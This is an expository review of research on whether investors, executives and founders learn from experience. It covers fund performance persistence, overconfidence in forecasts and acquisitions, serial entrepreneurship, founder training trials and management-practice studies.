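Persistence is clear in venture capital and weaker in buyouts. But investors could not have used this table to choose funds, because general partners usually raise a new fund three to five years into the life of the current one, and often earlier in venture capital. At that point many of the current fund's companies are still unsold, so its interim result depends partly on estimates of what they are worth.

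Harris and colleagues therefore ranked the previous funds again, using the results available about one quarter before the new fund made its first investment:

| Previous fund's quartile when the firm raised the next one | Next venture fund in top quartile | Next venture fund's average PME | Next buyout fund in top quartile | Next buyout fund's average PME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 33% | 1.81 | 26% | 1.19 |
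| Second | 28% | 1.38 | 26% | 1.19 |
| Third | 19% | 1.08 | 22% | 1.10 |
| Bottom | 18% | 1.01 | 19% | 1.15 |

For buyouts, the interim ranking had almost no predictive value. A firm in the top quartile had a 26% chance of repeating its success, compared with about 25% by chance, and the differences between the four rows were not statistically significant. For venture capital, the interim ranking still helped predict results, though much less than the final one would have.

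The loss is greatest among newer funds:

| Top-quartile funds followed by another top-quartile fund | New fund started before 2001 | New fund started after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture, using final results | 46% | 44% |
| Venture, using interim results | 39% | 30% |
| Buyout, using final results | 43% | 34% |
| Buyout, using interim results | 37% | 24% |

The early buyout figures come from about 30 funds each, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Some of the newest "final" results were also still provisional. Venture funds started in 2015 had 87% of their value in unsold companies at the end of 2020. Harris and colleagues got similar results when they left out funds started after 2012, but even the 2012 funds had 62% of their value in unsold companies.

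Interim results are misleading because funds' rankings change later. Only 54% of the buyout funds that were in the top quartile when their firm raised its next fund finished in the top quartile. About 40% of those in the third quartile at that point finished in the top half.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose that 54% of the funds that appear to be in the top quartile really are, and that their firms repeat this success 35% of the time. Suppose also that the firms behind the other 46% reach the top quartile about 20% of the time, like firms from the lower quartiles. Together, these firms would reach it about 28% of the time, which is close to the 26% that Harris and colleagues found. So a modest but real difference between firms can almost disappear when investors have to act on early results.

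Firms also choose when to raise money. Of the 383 buyout funds started after 2000 whose predecessor was in the data, only 39 followed a fund that was in the bottom quartile at the time. By the end of 2020, 59 of the predecessors were in the bottom quartile. Investors see few bad interim results, probably because some firms waited until their numbers looked better and others tried to raise money and failed.

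An investor could avoid unfinished results by looking at the fund before last, which is older and has sold more of its companies. That fund's result predicts the new fund's result in venture capital but not in buyouts, so delay is unlikely to be the only problem for buyout investors. Harris and colleagues suggest that buyout firms may have learned from one another as the industry grew, which would have reduced the differences between them. If so, competitors may have copied a buyout firm's advantage by the time its results are reliable.

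Insisting on a track record didn't help buyout investors either. First-time buyout funds had an average PME of 1.25, higher than the average in any row of the interim table. Among venture funds started after 2000, first-time funds averaged 1.45, compared with 1.37 for funds whose predecessor was in the top quartile at the time, although that difference could be chance. Some managers of first-time funds may have had long careers at other firms.

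Success at one kind of buyout may not transfer to another. When buyout firms launched a new type of fund alongside their original series, the new funds had an average PME of 0.88, compared with 1.16 for all buyout funds with a known predecessor. But there were only 25 of these new funds, and 22 similar venture funds showed no such drop.

Harris and colleagues found more persistence in venture capital than in buyouts, while Korteweg and Sørensen found that a venture firm's record is less informative than a buyout firm's. Overlap between funds may explain part of the difference, because Harris and colleagues didn't remove it from their tables. When Korteweg and Sørensen ran an ordinary regression using only funds that didn't overlap, they found no sign of persistence, though few funds were left to test. The teams also used different databases, periods and measures of return.

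The two studies disagree less about venture capital in practice than they seem to. In one, a venture firm with a top-quartile interim result has a 33% chance that its next fund will be top-quartile. In the other, a firm with five good funds has a 37% chance of being a top-quartile firm. These percentages measure different things, but both suggest that an investor should treat a good record as a modest advantage and look for other evidence. Korteweg and Sørensen recommend examining individual deals, the partners who made them and how the firm works.

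### Early success and access to deals

The lasting advantage that Korteweg and Sørensen found could come from anything that stays with a firm, including a reputation it first gained by luck, so a firm that keeps doing well isn't necessarily better at choosing companies.

Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, examined individual investments to find out why performance persists. Their sample contained 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), the business school where Samila works. They counted an investment as a success if the start-up later went public or, in some tests, if another company bought it.

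Nanda and colleagues found that each additional stock market listing among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on its later ones. That is a relative increase of 8%, since about 20% of all investments led to a listing. About half of this increase disappeared when they compared investments made in the same year, state and industry and at the same stage of a start-up's growth. Much of the advantage therefore came from where and when firms invested.

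The advantage also faded, and had largely gone by about the 60th company a firm backed, which is in the third or fourth fund for an average firm. Some unsuccessful firms had dropped out by then, but Nanda and colleagues found the same decline among firms that had survived long enough to back at least 31 companies.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether early success reflected a talent for picking or advising particular start-ups. If a firm first invested in young Californian software companies in 1995, for example, they looked at the average success of other venture firms' investments in such companies that year. That average can't reflect the firm's own talent for choosing or coaching individual start-ups. Yet the part of a firm's early success that these averages could explain predicted later success as strongly as the firm's own record did.

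When the successful firms moved into industries and regions that were new to them, they chose no better than firms that had started badly. This suggests that their success did not come from skill at spotting promising industries.

After early successes, firms did change the kind of deal they made. They joined larger groups of investors and invested in start-ups at later stages, when it was easier to see which ones were doing well. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the advantage that remained. Nanda and colleagues concluded that early success gives a firm better access to deals. Founders with several offers tend to prefer a famous investor, and earlier research found that they accept a lower price from one. Other venture firms also invite successful investors to join their deals. A firm that was lucky at first can therefore get better investments later, which makes its reputation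 look deserved.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't rule out skill. A skilled firm would also get more invitations, so adjusting for group size and deal stage could remove some of the effect of skill along with the effect of access.

Counting listings also misses other kinds of skill. A start-up that returns 100 times the money invested counts the same as one that returns three times the money. Nanda and colleagues also counted only a firm's first investment in each company, so they couldn't detect skill at deciding which struggling companies to stop funding. Many venture investors consider that skill one of the main differences between the best firms and the rest.

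Research on individual partners gives more direct evidence of skill. Michael Ewens and Matt Rhodes-Kropf found large and lasting differences in results between partners at the same venture firm. If good deals came only from the firm's name, its partners should do about equally well. But partners also have their own reputations and contacts, and as Nanda and colleagues point out, the study didn't separate these from skill at choosing or advising companies.

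Most plausibly, some venture investors are better than others, but the differences in their records are larger than the differences in their skill, because early luck also brings better opportunities. This limits what anyone can learn by copying a successful firm. A junior partner or an AI system trained on the firm's past decisions might learn to recognise the start-ups the firm would choose, but still do worse because those start-ups would rather take money from the famous firm.

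## Why executives stay overconfident despite feedback

Many finance chiefs are still badly overconfident after years of predicting the next year's stock market return, even though they find out within a year how far off each prediction was and nobody disputes the number. Such forecasts should be much easier to learn from than venture investments, where an investor waits more than a decade for a fund's result and then has to work out how much of it was luck. Store managers who get a clear ranking every quarter are also badly overconfident.

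"Overconfidence" can refer to three different errors. Suppose a sales director predicts sales of $12 million, is almost certain they will be between $11.5 million and $12.5 million, and thinks she is in the top three of the company's ten sales directors. Sales are $10 million, and she ranks sixth. She has overestimated her results, given too narrow a range, and ranked herself too high. A person can make one of these errors without the others. Chief financial officers, for example, predict the stock market without much bias on average, but their ranges are far too narrow.

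### Ranges that are a third of the right width

From 2001 to 2011, researchers at Duke University asked US finance chiefs every quarter what the S&P 500 would return over the next year. Each gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they had judged these odds well, the return would have landed between the low and high figures about 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed 13,346 of these forecasts in *Managerial Miscalibration* and found that it did so only 36% of the time.

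The average range was −2.7% to 11.8%, which is 14.5 points wide. Since 1950, the middle 80% of yearly returns had run from −13.4% to 28.8%, which is 42.2 points wide.

The 13,346 forecasts aren't independent tests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same market. The market crashed after the early 2008 survey, and the return fell outside the ranges of all 280 finance chiefs. But crashes explain only part of the problem, since the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the misses either, since finance chiefs who did badly on a compound growth puzzle gave ranges about as wide as the others did.

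Predicting the stock market is not a finance chief's main job, so in 2007 the researchers also asked them what return they expected on their companies' own investments. Their answers implied that returns would typically vary by about 5 percentage points, while actual returns on capital at public companies varied by about 36. The comparison is rough, but those who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects.

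A company can borrow too much if its forecast ranges are too narrow. If a finance chief expects $15 million in cash next year, give or take $2 million, a loan with payments of $10 million a year looks safe. If the true uncertainty is $10 million either way, the company might not be able to pay.

Ben-David and colleagues found modest links between the width of finance chiefs' forecast ranges and their companies' debt and investment. When one-year ranges were one standard deviation narrower, debt was about 1.3 percentage points higher as a share of assets, against an average of 22.5%. Narrower ten-year ranges went with investment about 0.6 points higher, against an average of 8.7%. But the one-year ranges didn't clearly predict investment, and the ten-year ranges didn't clearly predict debt. Investment also rose slightly after finance chiefs with narrow ten-year ranges took office, though companies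 that plan to expand may hire more confident people.

### What finance chiefs do after a miss

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) used the same survey to follow individual finance chiefs over time. Across 14,800 forecasts, the average predicted return and the average actual return were both 5.0%. But the finance chiefs' 80% confidence ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time, and 24% of the time from late 2011.

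Finance chiefs learned from their misses, but much too little. Those who missed had given ranges 12.3 points wide on average, and they made their next ones about 2 points wider, when they needed a width of about 40. They widened their ranges by 3 points after a miss on their first forecast, but not at all after a miss on their ninth. The respondent who made the most forecasts, 44 in all, started with a range of 5 points, averaged 13 after 17 more forecasts, and still averaged about 13 at the end.

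They also reacted too strongly to success. A well-calibrated forecaster hits four times as often as she misses, so to keep her ranges steady she has to widen them four times as much after a miss as she narrows them after a hit. The finance chiefs instead narrowed their ranges by about 5.6 points after a hit and widened them by 2 after a miss. Those adjustments cancel out when 26% of forecasts are hits, and the actual figure in this group was 28%. In other words, their way of responding to feedback could have kept them overconfident indefinitely. (Part of the narrowing may just be people returning to their usual range after an unusually wide one.)

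Boutros and colleagues explain the slow learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In simplified form, a finance chief updates her estimate of how much the market varies like this:

new variance = (n × old variance + error²) / (n + 1)

The variance is the square of the error she typically expects, and n measures her conviction, as the number of years of evidence she treats her belief as resting on. Suppose two finance chiefs both expect a typical error of 5.5 points, which gives an 80% range about 14.6 points wide. Each then misses by 17 points every year, so the right width would be about 45:

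| Strength of conviction | Range at the start | After one miss | After ten misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if from 10 years of evidence | 14.6 | 19.4 | 33.5 |
| As if from 100 years of evidence | 14.6 | 15.2 | 19.4 |

With misses of this size, the 2-point widening in the survey corresponds to an n of about 34, which means the finance chiefs behaved as if they had already watched that many years of very calm markets.

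The model also predicts that the most overconfident people will learn least, because a narrow range tends to go with strong conviction. As predicted, finance chiefs whose early ranges averaged less than 10 points widened them by only 0.3 points after a miss, while those who started above 20 points widened them by 7.4.

But the model doesn't explain why finance chiefs were so sure initially, when anyone can look up past market returns. It also doesn't easily explain how much they narrowed their ranges after a successful forecast. With an n of 34, even a perfect forecast should narrow the range by less than 2%. The actual narrowing was much larger, and the model can fit it only if people with wide ranges revise their beliefs far more readily.

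Finance chiefs seem to correct themselves a little when they make an unusual prediction. *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity* (Sonsino and Roth, 2025) found that those who made extreme forecasts gave wider ranges. Even so, the optimistic ones allowed for less than half the volatility implied by option prices.

Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and researchers have credited this to their frequent feedback. A forecaster who makes one forecast a day gets 44 results in about six weeks. Perhaps executives would learn too if their results came faster and mattered more to them.

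### Store managers who misremember their rankings

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies store managers at a food and drink chain who get clear, regular feedback. The company ranks them every quarter on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review. The profit measure adjusts for differences between stores. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses it with a superior, and the typical bonus adds about 22% to base pay.

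Late in 2015, Huffman and colleagues offered 239 managers about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter. Of those who made a prediction, 47% predicted too high a finish and 17% too low. That alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because a manager can make a sensible prediction and then have bad luck. So the researchers compared the predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's earlier rankings. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% predicted a better result than the model did and 21% a worse one.

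Experience didn't make managers' predictions more accurate. Those with at least two years in the job predicted the right fifth 35% of the time, compared with 36% for newer managers.

The researchers also asked managers to recall their rank from an earlier quarter, which the managers had learned roughly two months earlier, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places. On average, managers remembered their rank as more than 30 places better than it was, in a chain of roughly 300 stores. Of those who answered, 56% had flattering memories and 24% had unflattering ones. The best performers remembered accurately, so it was possible to answer correctly.

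Managers who remembered a better result than they had achieved were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking than others with the same actual result. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people misremember in this way because they want to think well of themselves or stay motivated, and then base their predictions on those memories. Overconfidence could also cause the memory error, since a manager who has forgotten her rank and thinks she is good at her job will guess that it was good.

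In either case, quarterly feedback with money at stake didn't eliminate overconfidence. The managers had to answer from memory. At work they could look up the ranking, but that helps only if they do it. Anyone who trains an AI system on managers' accounts of their past decisions should check those accounts against company records.

### Paying owners to forecast better

Small-business owners also forecast badly, even when good forecasts earn them money. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) worked with a large US payments company, so they could check forecasts against actual payments instead of owners' later reports. Between 2019 and 2024, 6,594 firms made 18,060 forecasts of the sales the company would process for them over the next three months. Owners usually earned $25 for coming within 10% of the true figure.

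Only 18% of the forecasts were that close. The average forecast was 16% too high, and 39% of results fell outside the range between the owner's lowest and highest scenarios. Owners also repeated their errors, and their mistakes still helped predict their forecasts about two years later. Most of these firms are tiny, with a median of two employees, and large companies with professional forecasters probably do better.

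Bloom and colleagues then ran four randomized trials to see what would help:

| What the researchers gave owners | Change in the share of forecasts within 10% |
|---|---|
| A dashboard of their own recent sales | Up about 2 percentage points |
| A larger reward for accuracy | Up 0.9 points for each extra $100 |
| Up to ten practice forecasts for an imaginary business | No measurable change |
| An exercise in imagining different scenarios | No measurable change |

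None of the improvements lasted until the next survey, even though owners could open the dashboard at any time and the researchers estimated that using it was worth about $500 an hour in survey rewards alone.

The largest reward, $400, removed about three quarters of the owners' average optimism, so they could evidently be more realistic when it paid. But their forecasts became only slightly more accurate, because some owners had always been much too pessimistic and all of them made other errors.

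### Overconfident chief executives and acquisitions

Overconfidence costs companies more when it affects acquisitions. In theory, it could lead to more acquisitions or fewer. An overconfident chief executive overestimates what she can do with another company, but she also thinks investors undervalue her own, so she may refuse to issue shares to pay for a deal. Overconfidence should therefore increase acquisitions most clearly in companies with plenty of cash, which don't need to issue shares.

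In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate used stock options to identify overconfident chief executives at 394 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. These options give executives the right to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Because an executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, it is usually wise to use the options once the shares have risen far enough and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate counted chief executives as overconfident if they kept their options until just before they expired.

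Overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than other chief executives. If 10% of the others made one in a given year, about 15.5% of the overconfident ones would. The difference was largest for deals outside the company's own industry and deals that needed no outside money. Investors also reacted worse to their deals. The acquirer's shares lost 0.90% on average over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million.

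Executives may keep their options for reasons other than overconfidence. They may know good news that investors don't, enjoy risk, want to delay taxes or procrastinate. Malmendier and Tate reply that executives who held on typically did worse than if they had sold and diversified, which shouldn't have happened if they had good inside information. Executives who enjoyed risk would also have little reason to prefer paying cash for acquisitions and buying companies in other industries.

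They also tried a separate measure, based on whether the business press called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" rather than, say, "cautious" or "frugal", and got similar results. This strengthens the evidence, though journalists may call executives confident because of the acquisitions they make. Overall, the evidence for a link is fairly good, but three days of share prices reflect what investors expected from a deal, which can differ from how it turned out.

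Keeping stock options suggests that a chief executive expects too much from the company. The finance chiefs in the Duke survey were overconfident in a different way. Their market forecasts were about right on average, but their ranges were too narrow. A board that corrected one of these problems could still have the other.

### Whether overconfidence pays

Overconfidence may persist partly because it is useful. A store manager who expects to finish near the top may work harder to get there. Huffman and colleagues found that overconfident managers performed no worse than others. Extra effort may have made up for their bad predictions, or the predictions may have had little effect on how they ran their stores.

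Overconfidence could also help a company innovate. Suppose a new product costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of bringing in $50 million. Its expected revenue is $15 million, so shareholders who own many companies should want it. A manager who expects to be fired if it fails may turn it down, while one who believes the chance is 60% will go ahead. But if she doubles every probability, she may also launch a product with a 15% chance, which loses $2.5 million on average. Malmendier and Tate accept that overconfidence can create value by offsetting excessive caution, but they found no sign of this in acquisitions.

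The way companies choose executives may better explain their overconfidence. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job. Suppose a company has 500 cautious managers whose results typically vary by 5 points and 500 bold ones whose results vary by 15, with the same average. If it promotes everyone who beats the average by 15 points, it will promote about 79 bold managers and probably at most one cautious manager. Overconfident managers would then be more likely to become executives even though their results are no better on average.

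Some evidence suggests that executives' overconfidence hurts their companies. Bloom and colleagues found that firms with more accurate forecasts were larger, grew faster and were more likely to survive. Good management could explain both the accuracy and the growth, so this is only weak evidence that better forecasts cause success.

A company can limit the harm from executives' overconfidence without making them less overconfident. For example, it could keep a finance chief's best guess about the stock market's return but replace the range around it with one based on historical returns, which is almost three times as wide. This works because there are decades of yearly market returns to use. A company that makes two or three acquisitions in a decade has too few of its own to do the same, so it would have to use data from other companies' deals.

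## What founders and acquirers learn from doing it again

If people learn to run companies by doing it, founders should do better with their second company than with their first, and a company that has bought ten others should be better at acquisitions than one making its first. But experienced people might also do better because they were talented from the start, or because an early success made it easier for them to raise money and hire good staff.

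### Founders with venture capital

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that raised venture capital up to 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. These are their estimates for otherwise similar companies:

| Founder's history | Chance of success |
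|---|---|
| First company | 20.9% |
| Earlier company failed | 21.8% |
| Earlier company succeeded | 30.3% |

"Failed" here means only that the company didn't go public, so the failures include some companies that their founders sold at a profit. The results were similar when Gompers and colleagues also counted companies sold for more than $50 million as successes.

Founders who had failed before did about as well as first-time founders. Gompers and colleagues concluded that experience alone doesn't improve a founder's chances, and that skill probably explains much of why previously successful founders did better.

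But if talent alone explained this, founders who had failed should do worse than beginners, because a failure is some evidence of less talent. Suppose a fifth of founders have a 49% chance of success every time and the rest have 14%. Then 21% of first companies succeed, and founders who succeeded once have a 30% chance of doing it again, as in the real data. But founders who failed have an 18.5% chance the next time, about three points below the actual figure.

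Those three points could come from learning or from investors' choices about which founders to back again. Only about 7% of the founders who failed the first time appear in the data with a second company, compared with about 12% of those who succeeded. Many of the others ran out of time before the data ended. If investors backed the most promising of the failed founders, that group would do better than failed founders in general even if nobody had learned anything.

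Comparing founders' later companies with their own first ones doesn't solve this. Founders who came back had succeeded with 36.7% of their first companies and 29.1% of their later ones. The drop probably reflects which founders came back, not a decline in their ability. A first success made it easier to raise money for another company, so an unusually large share of returning founders had done well the first time.

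Better investors don't seem to explain the advantage of previously successful founders. Among companies backed by the same venture capital firm, these founders still had a 28.9% chance of success, compared with 17.5% for beginners. Having an experienced investor made almost no difference to their chances, but raised a beginner's from 14.3% to 20.9%. Personal wealth doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. Rich founders could have paid for the early stages themselves and kept more of the company, but previously successful founders raised venture capital earlier than beginners did.

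Access to staff and customers is harder to rule out, and Gompers and colleagues think it matters. Good engineers may prefer to join someone who has succeeded before, and customers may worry less that the company will disappear.

Gompers and colleagues also argued that some founders are good at choosing which industry to enter and when. Of the computer companies started in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those started in 1985. Founders who picked a good industry and year the first time tended to do so again, which shouldn't happen if the first choice was luck.

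This is weaker evidence than it seems. The link between founders' first and later timing shrank by almost 90%, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers adjusted for the industry and year of the later company. Most of the repeated good timing came from the internet and biotechnology booms. A founder who spent the 1990s in computing could have started two well-timed companies without foreseeing anything. The adjustment leaves little variation to explain, so the result doesn't prove that good timing is luck, but it gives little reason to call good timing a skill.

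### Shopkeepers in Texas

Small shops give their owners much quicker results. *Serial Entrepreneurship* (Lafontaine and Shaw, 2016) covers every business selling retail goods or services that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011. Half of them closed within 24 months, according to MacBride (2014), who interviewed Shaw for Stanford's business school. By comparison, founders in the venture capital data took more than five years on average to get from their first company to their second.

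About a quarter of the Texas businesses belonged to people who had opened one before. These businesses lasted longer, and owners tended to keep each new one open longer than the last. The improvement carried over to unrelated trades, so someone who had run a repair shop did better with a hair salon. This suggests owners were learning skills that every shop needs, perhaps how to negotiate a lease or keep enough cash for a bad month.

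Lafontaine and Shaw tried to rule out talent as an explanation by comparing each owner's later businesses with their earlier ones. A talented owner should do well every time, so an improvement suggests learning. Access to investors is also a less likely explanation here than in technology, where outside money matters far more. A landlord or bank may still prefer an owner with a record, though.

The comparison can exaggerate learning, though, because owners are more likely to open another shop when the last one closes. Suppose every shop has an equal chance of lasting one year or ten, and owners try again only after a one-year shop. Everyone who tries again would have had a first shop that lasted one year, and their second shops would last 5.5 years on average, even if nobody had learned anything.

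I still expect some of the improvement to be real, since shopkeepers see within days what sells and within months whether they can pay the rent.

However, a shop can stay open without making money, and an owner who closes a hopeless shop after six months may have learned more than one who keeps it going for six years.

### Learning in other people's companies

Founders can also learn before they start. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) used US government records to study the ages of successful founders. The records covered 2.7 million founders of companies that later hired at least one person, according to NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*. Their average age at founding was 42. For the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 companies, the average was 45, and the pattern was similar in high-technology industries.

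Age alone is weak evidence of learning, because older founders also have more savings and know more people. Work experience is more specific evidence. Founders who had worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed, especially when their experience was longer and closer to the new company's business.

An employee of a medical device company might see several products succeed or fail in ten years without starting a company each time. She also learns which hospitals buy quickly and what regulators ask for. Gompers and colleagues cite earlier research which found that start-ups founded by former employees of prominent medical device companies got their products approved sooner and attracted higher valuations. But those employees may have been unusually able to begin with, and a well-known former employer may have impressed investors. Nobody assigned founders to industries at random,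 so this is indirect evidence of learning.

### What a lucky acquisition teaches

Companies that buy other companies have fewer attempts than shopkeepers, and their results are harder to interpret. Suppose a manufacturer buys a competitor, combines the two sales teams within a month and sees profits rise. Its managers credit the speed of combining the teams, but demand was growing across the industry and profits would have risen anyway. They then buy a software company, combine the sales teams just as quickly, and lose the people who understood its customers.

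This is superstitious learning, which Barbara Levitt and James March described in 1988. It is especially likely when results depend little on what managers do, as in a boom, when almost any habit looks good. If half of all acquisitions succeeded whatever the buyer did, one in eight companies that made three acquisitions would succeed at all three, and their managers would probably credit their method.

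In 1999, Jerayr Haleblian and Sydney Finkelstein found a U-shaped relationship between experience and performance in 449 acquisitions. Companies with a little experience did worse than both beginners and companies with a lot. Haleblian and Finkelstein argued that companies that have made a few acquisitions apply the lessons from them to targets that only look similar, while more experienced companies have learned to tell them apart. Acquisitions also went better when the target resembled earlier targets. *A little bit of knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2017) applies the same idea to Swedish founders deciding whether to give up a business.

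The U shape fits superstitious learning but doesn't prove it, because it could have other causes. A company may buy the most obvious bargain first, which would make its next few acquisitions look worse. Companies whose early acquisitions went badly may also stop, so those that reach their tenth may have been better at acquisitions from the start.

Maurizio Zollo tested the idea more directly in 2009, using acquisitions by US banks. Managers who thought their earlier acquisitions had been more successful tended to do worse on the next one. Luck alone wouldn't explain this, because if the earlier successes were lucky, the next acquisition should be about average, not worse than other banks'. Overconfidence is a plausible reason, though managers who were pleased with small acquisitions may also have attempted larger, harder ones.

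Managers often have little to go on besides that feeling of success, because a bank that regularly makes acquisitions chooses its next targets before the results of the last deal are clear.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Randomized trials can separate the effect of training from founders' talent, because chance decides who gets the training. In the first such trial, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), 116 Italian start-ups attended ten training sessions. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three later ones, for a total of 759 firms.

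In every trial, both groups took a business course with the same instructors. About 80% of the content was identical, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's trial register. Everyone learned to interview customers, run surveys and describe a business on a one-page diagram. Founders in the treatment group also had to explain why their business should work, turn that explanation into predictions that could prove wrong, and design tests for them.

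One founder in London sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers didn't understand technical details and only wanted to solve a problem. He predicted that memory cards would sell better if he advertised them for particular devices. He tried it, and they did. The cards grew to a third of his business.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. Here is how the treatment group differed from the other founders:

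| Trial | Firms | Share who dropped their idea | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

Overall, roughly 39% of the treatment group dropped their idea, compared with 29% of the others, and they dropped it about 2.7 weeks sooner.

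### Why giving up can be a good result

Dropping an idea counts as a benefit here because a founder's time and savings are limited. Suppose a founder has enough money for two years, and each of her ideas has a 20% chance of being good. If she spends both years on the first idea, her chance of success is 20%. If she can test an idea reliably in six months, she can try four, and the chance that at least one is good is 59%.

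But this depends on how accurate the tests are. If they wrongly reject three quarters of the good ideas, her chance falls to about 19%, and she would have done slightly better to stay with her first idea. So a higher rate of giving up is good news only if founders are giving up bad ideas.

In *Scientific Decision-Making, Project Selection and Longer-Term Outcomes*, Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024) analyzed data on 382 founders from two of these trials and found that the extra dropping was associated with more accurate judgment of a project's value. This is encouraging, but the value of a dropped idea has to be estimated because nobody sees what it would have earned.

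### How much to trust the trials

The effect on dropping ideas is the most reliable result. It points the same way in all four trials, and the combined figure is unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect of training on changing course, or pivoting, is much less settled. The 2016 trial found that trained founders made more major changes to their product or target customers, but the later trials did not. A working paper on all four trials reported that training led to fewer such changes. In the published version, trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to change course exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues describe this as a more focused search. That may be right, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

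The revenue result is fragile too. Only the Turin trial shows a statistically significant effect by itself. Many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a simple comparison of the two groups has a standard error of about €6,000, and a difference of €7,000 could easily be due to chance. Camuffo and colleagues get a smaller margin of error from a method that groups firms by instructor and adjusts for other differences. The largest firm alone adds about €3,900 to its group's average, which is more than half of the effect if it was in the treatment group.

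It is also unclear how the training works. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that it makes founders search more efficiently, which should lead them to drop fewer ideas, and makes them more doubtful, which should lead them to drop more. The theory could therefore have explained either an increase or a decrease in dropped ideas. The training raised founders' scores for scientific thinking by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, and some of that gain may reflect a change in vocabulary, since the scores were based on how founders talked on the phone.

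Other researchers haven't yet confirmed the findings. FORRT's record lists one successful replication of the 2016 trial, the 2024 paper by a team that included some of the same researchers.

### The parts of the job people seem to learn

People seem to learn the parts of business that give them frequent, fairly clear feedback. Shop owners probably get better at running shops, and employees learn how an industry works by working in it for years. The trials also show that founders can learn within months to question an idea and drop it sooner, which is useful even if the effect on revenue is small.

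There is much less evidence that people get better at large, rare decisions by repeating them. Venture-backed founders who had failed did little better the next time than first-time founders, and making a few acquisitions may even leave a company worse at choosing or managing the next one. Past success predicts future success for founders, and to some extent for venture investors, but talent and reputation could explain much of that.

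## Management practices that can be written down and taught

A manager can learn from other companies' results as well as her own. Suppose recording every machine breakdown raised a factory's return on assets by 2 percentage points, while luck moved that return by about 10 points a year. One factory would need about a century of its own results to distinguish the gain from luck. But if 400 factories joined a test and a randomly chosen half started keeping these records, the average returns of the two halves would differ by about two standard errors after one year. Someone could then write the result down as a rule that other managers could follow without repeating the test.

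This works for practices that many firms can use in much the same way, and economists have spent about 20 years identifying them.

### Scoring management by telephone

The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began the World Management Survey in the early 2000s. It measures 18 management practices, covering monitoring (whether a factory tracks its output and follows up on problems), targets (whether its goals are demanding and staff understand them) and incentives (whether it promotes good workers and deals with bad ones). An interviewer scores each practice from 1 to 5, and the average is the firm's management score.

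Managers would probably overrate themselves if asked for a score, as the store managers did when they recalled their rankings, so the survey doesn't tell them they are being scored. They know only that the interview is about management practices, according to Bloom and Van Reenen, quoted in Bet On It's *How Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries*. Interviewers ask open questions, such as how a manager monitors production, because asking whether he monitors it daily would invite him to say yes. Interviewers also don't know how well the company is doing, so its profits can't influence the score.

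Firms with higher scores tend to be more productive, make more profit and survive longer. *The World Management Survey at 18*, a review of the project, links performance to managerial structures as well as managerial talent. The structures matter here because other firms can copy them.

A correlation between a management practice and profit doesn't show that adopting the practice would help. Suppose 100 firms with able owners earn 12% a year, and 100 firms with less able owners earn 6%. In the first group 80 firms track defects, and in the second 20 do. The firms that track defects then earn 10.8% on average and the rest earn 7.2%, even if tracking does nothing. Profitable firms may also be able to afford practices that struggling firms can't.

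### Consultants in Indian weaving mills

A randomized trial avoids this problem. In 2008, Bloom and several other economists started one with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. The firms were 20 years old on average and employed about 270 people each, which is large by Indian standards.

For the trial reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues hired an international consulting firm to introduce 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, covering factory operations, quality, inventory, staff and orders. Many of the practices were very basic. Before the trial, 93% of the plants that later got the full programme recorded quality defects, but only 29% checked them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

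The consultants spent a month at each plant in the trial, including the control plants, and gave it a detailed diagnosis with recommendations. They then spent four more months in the treatment plants helping managers carry out the recommendations. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* that productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

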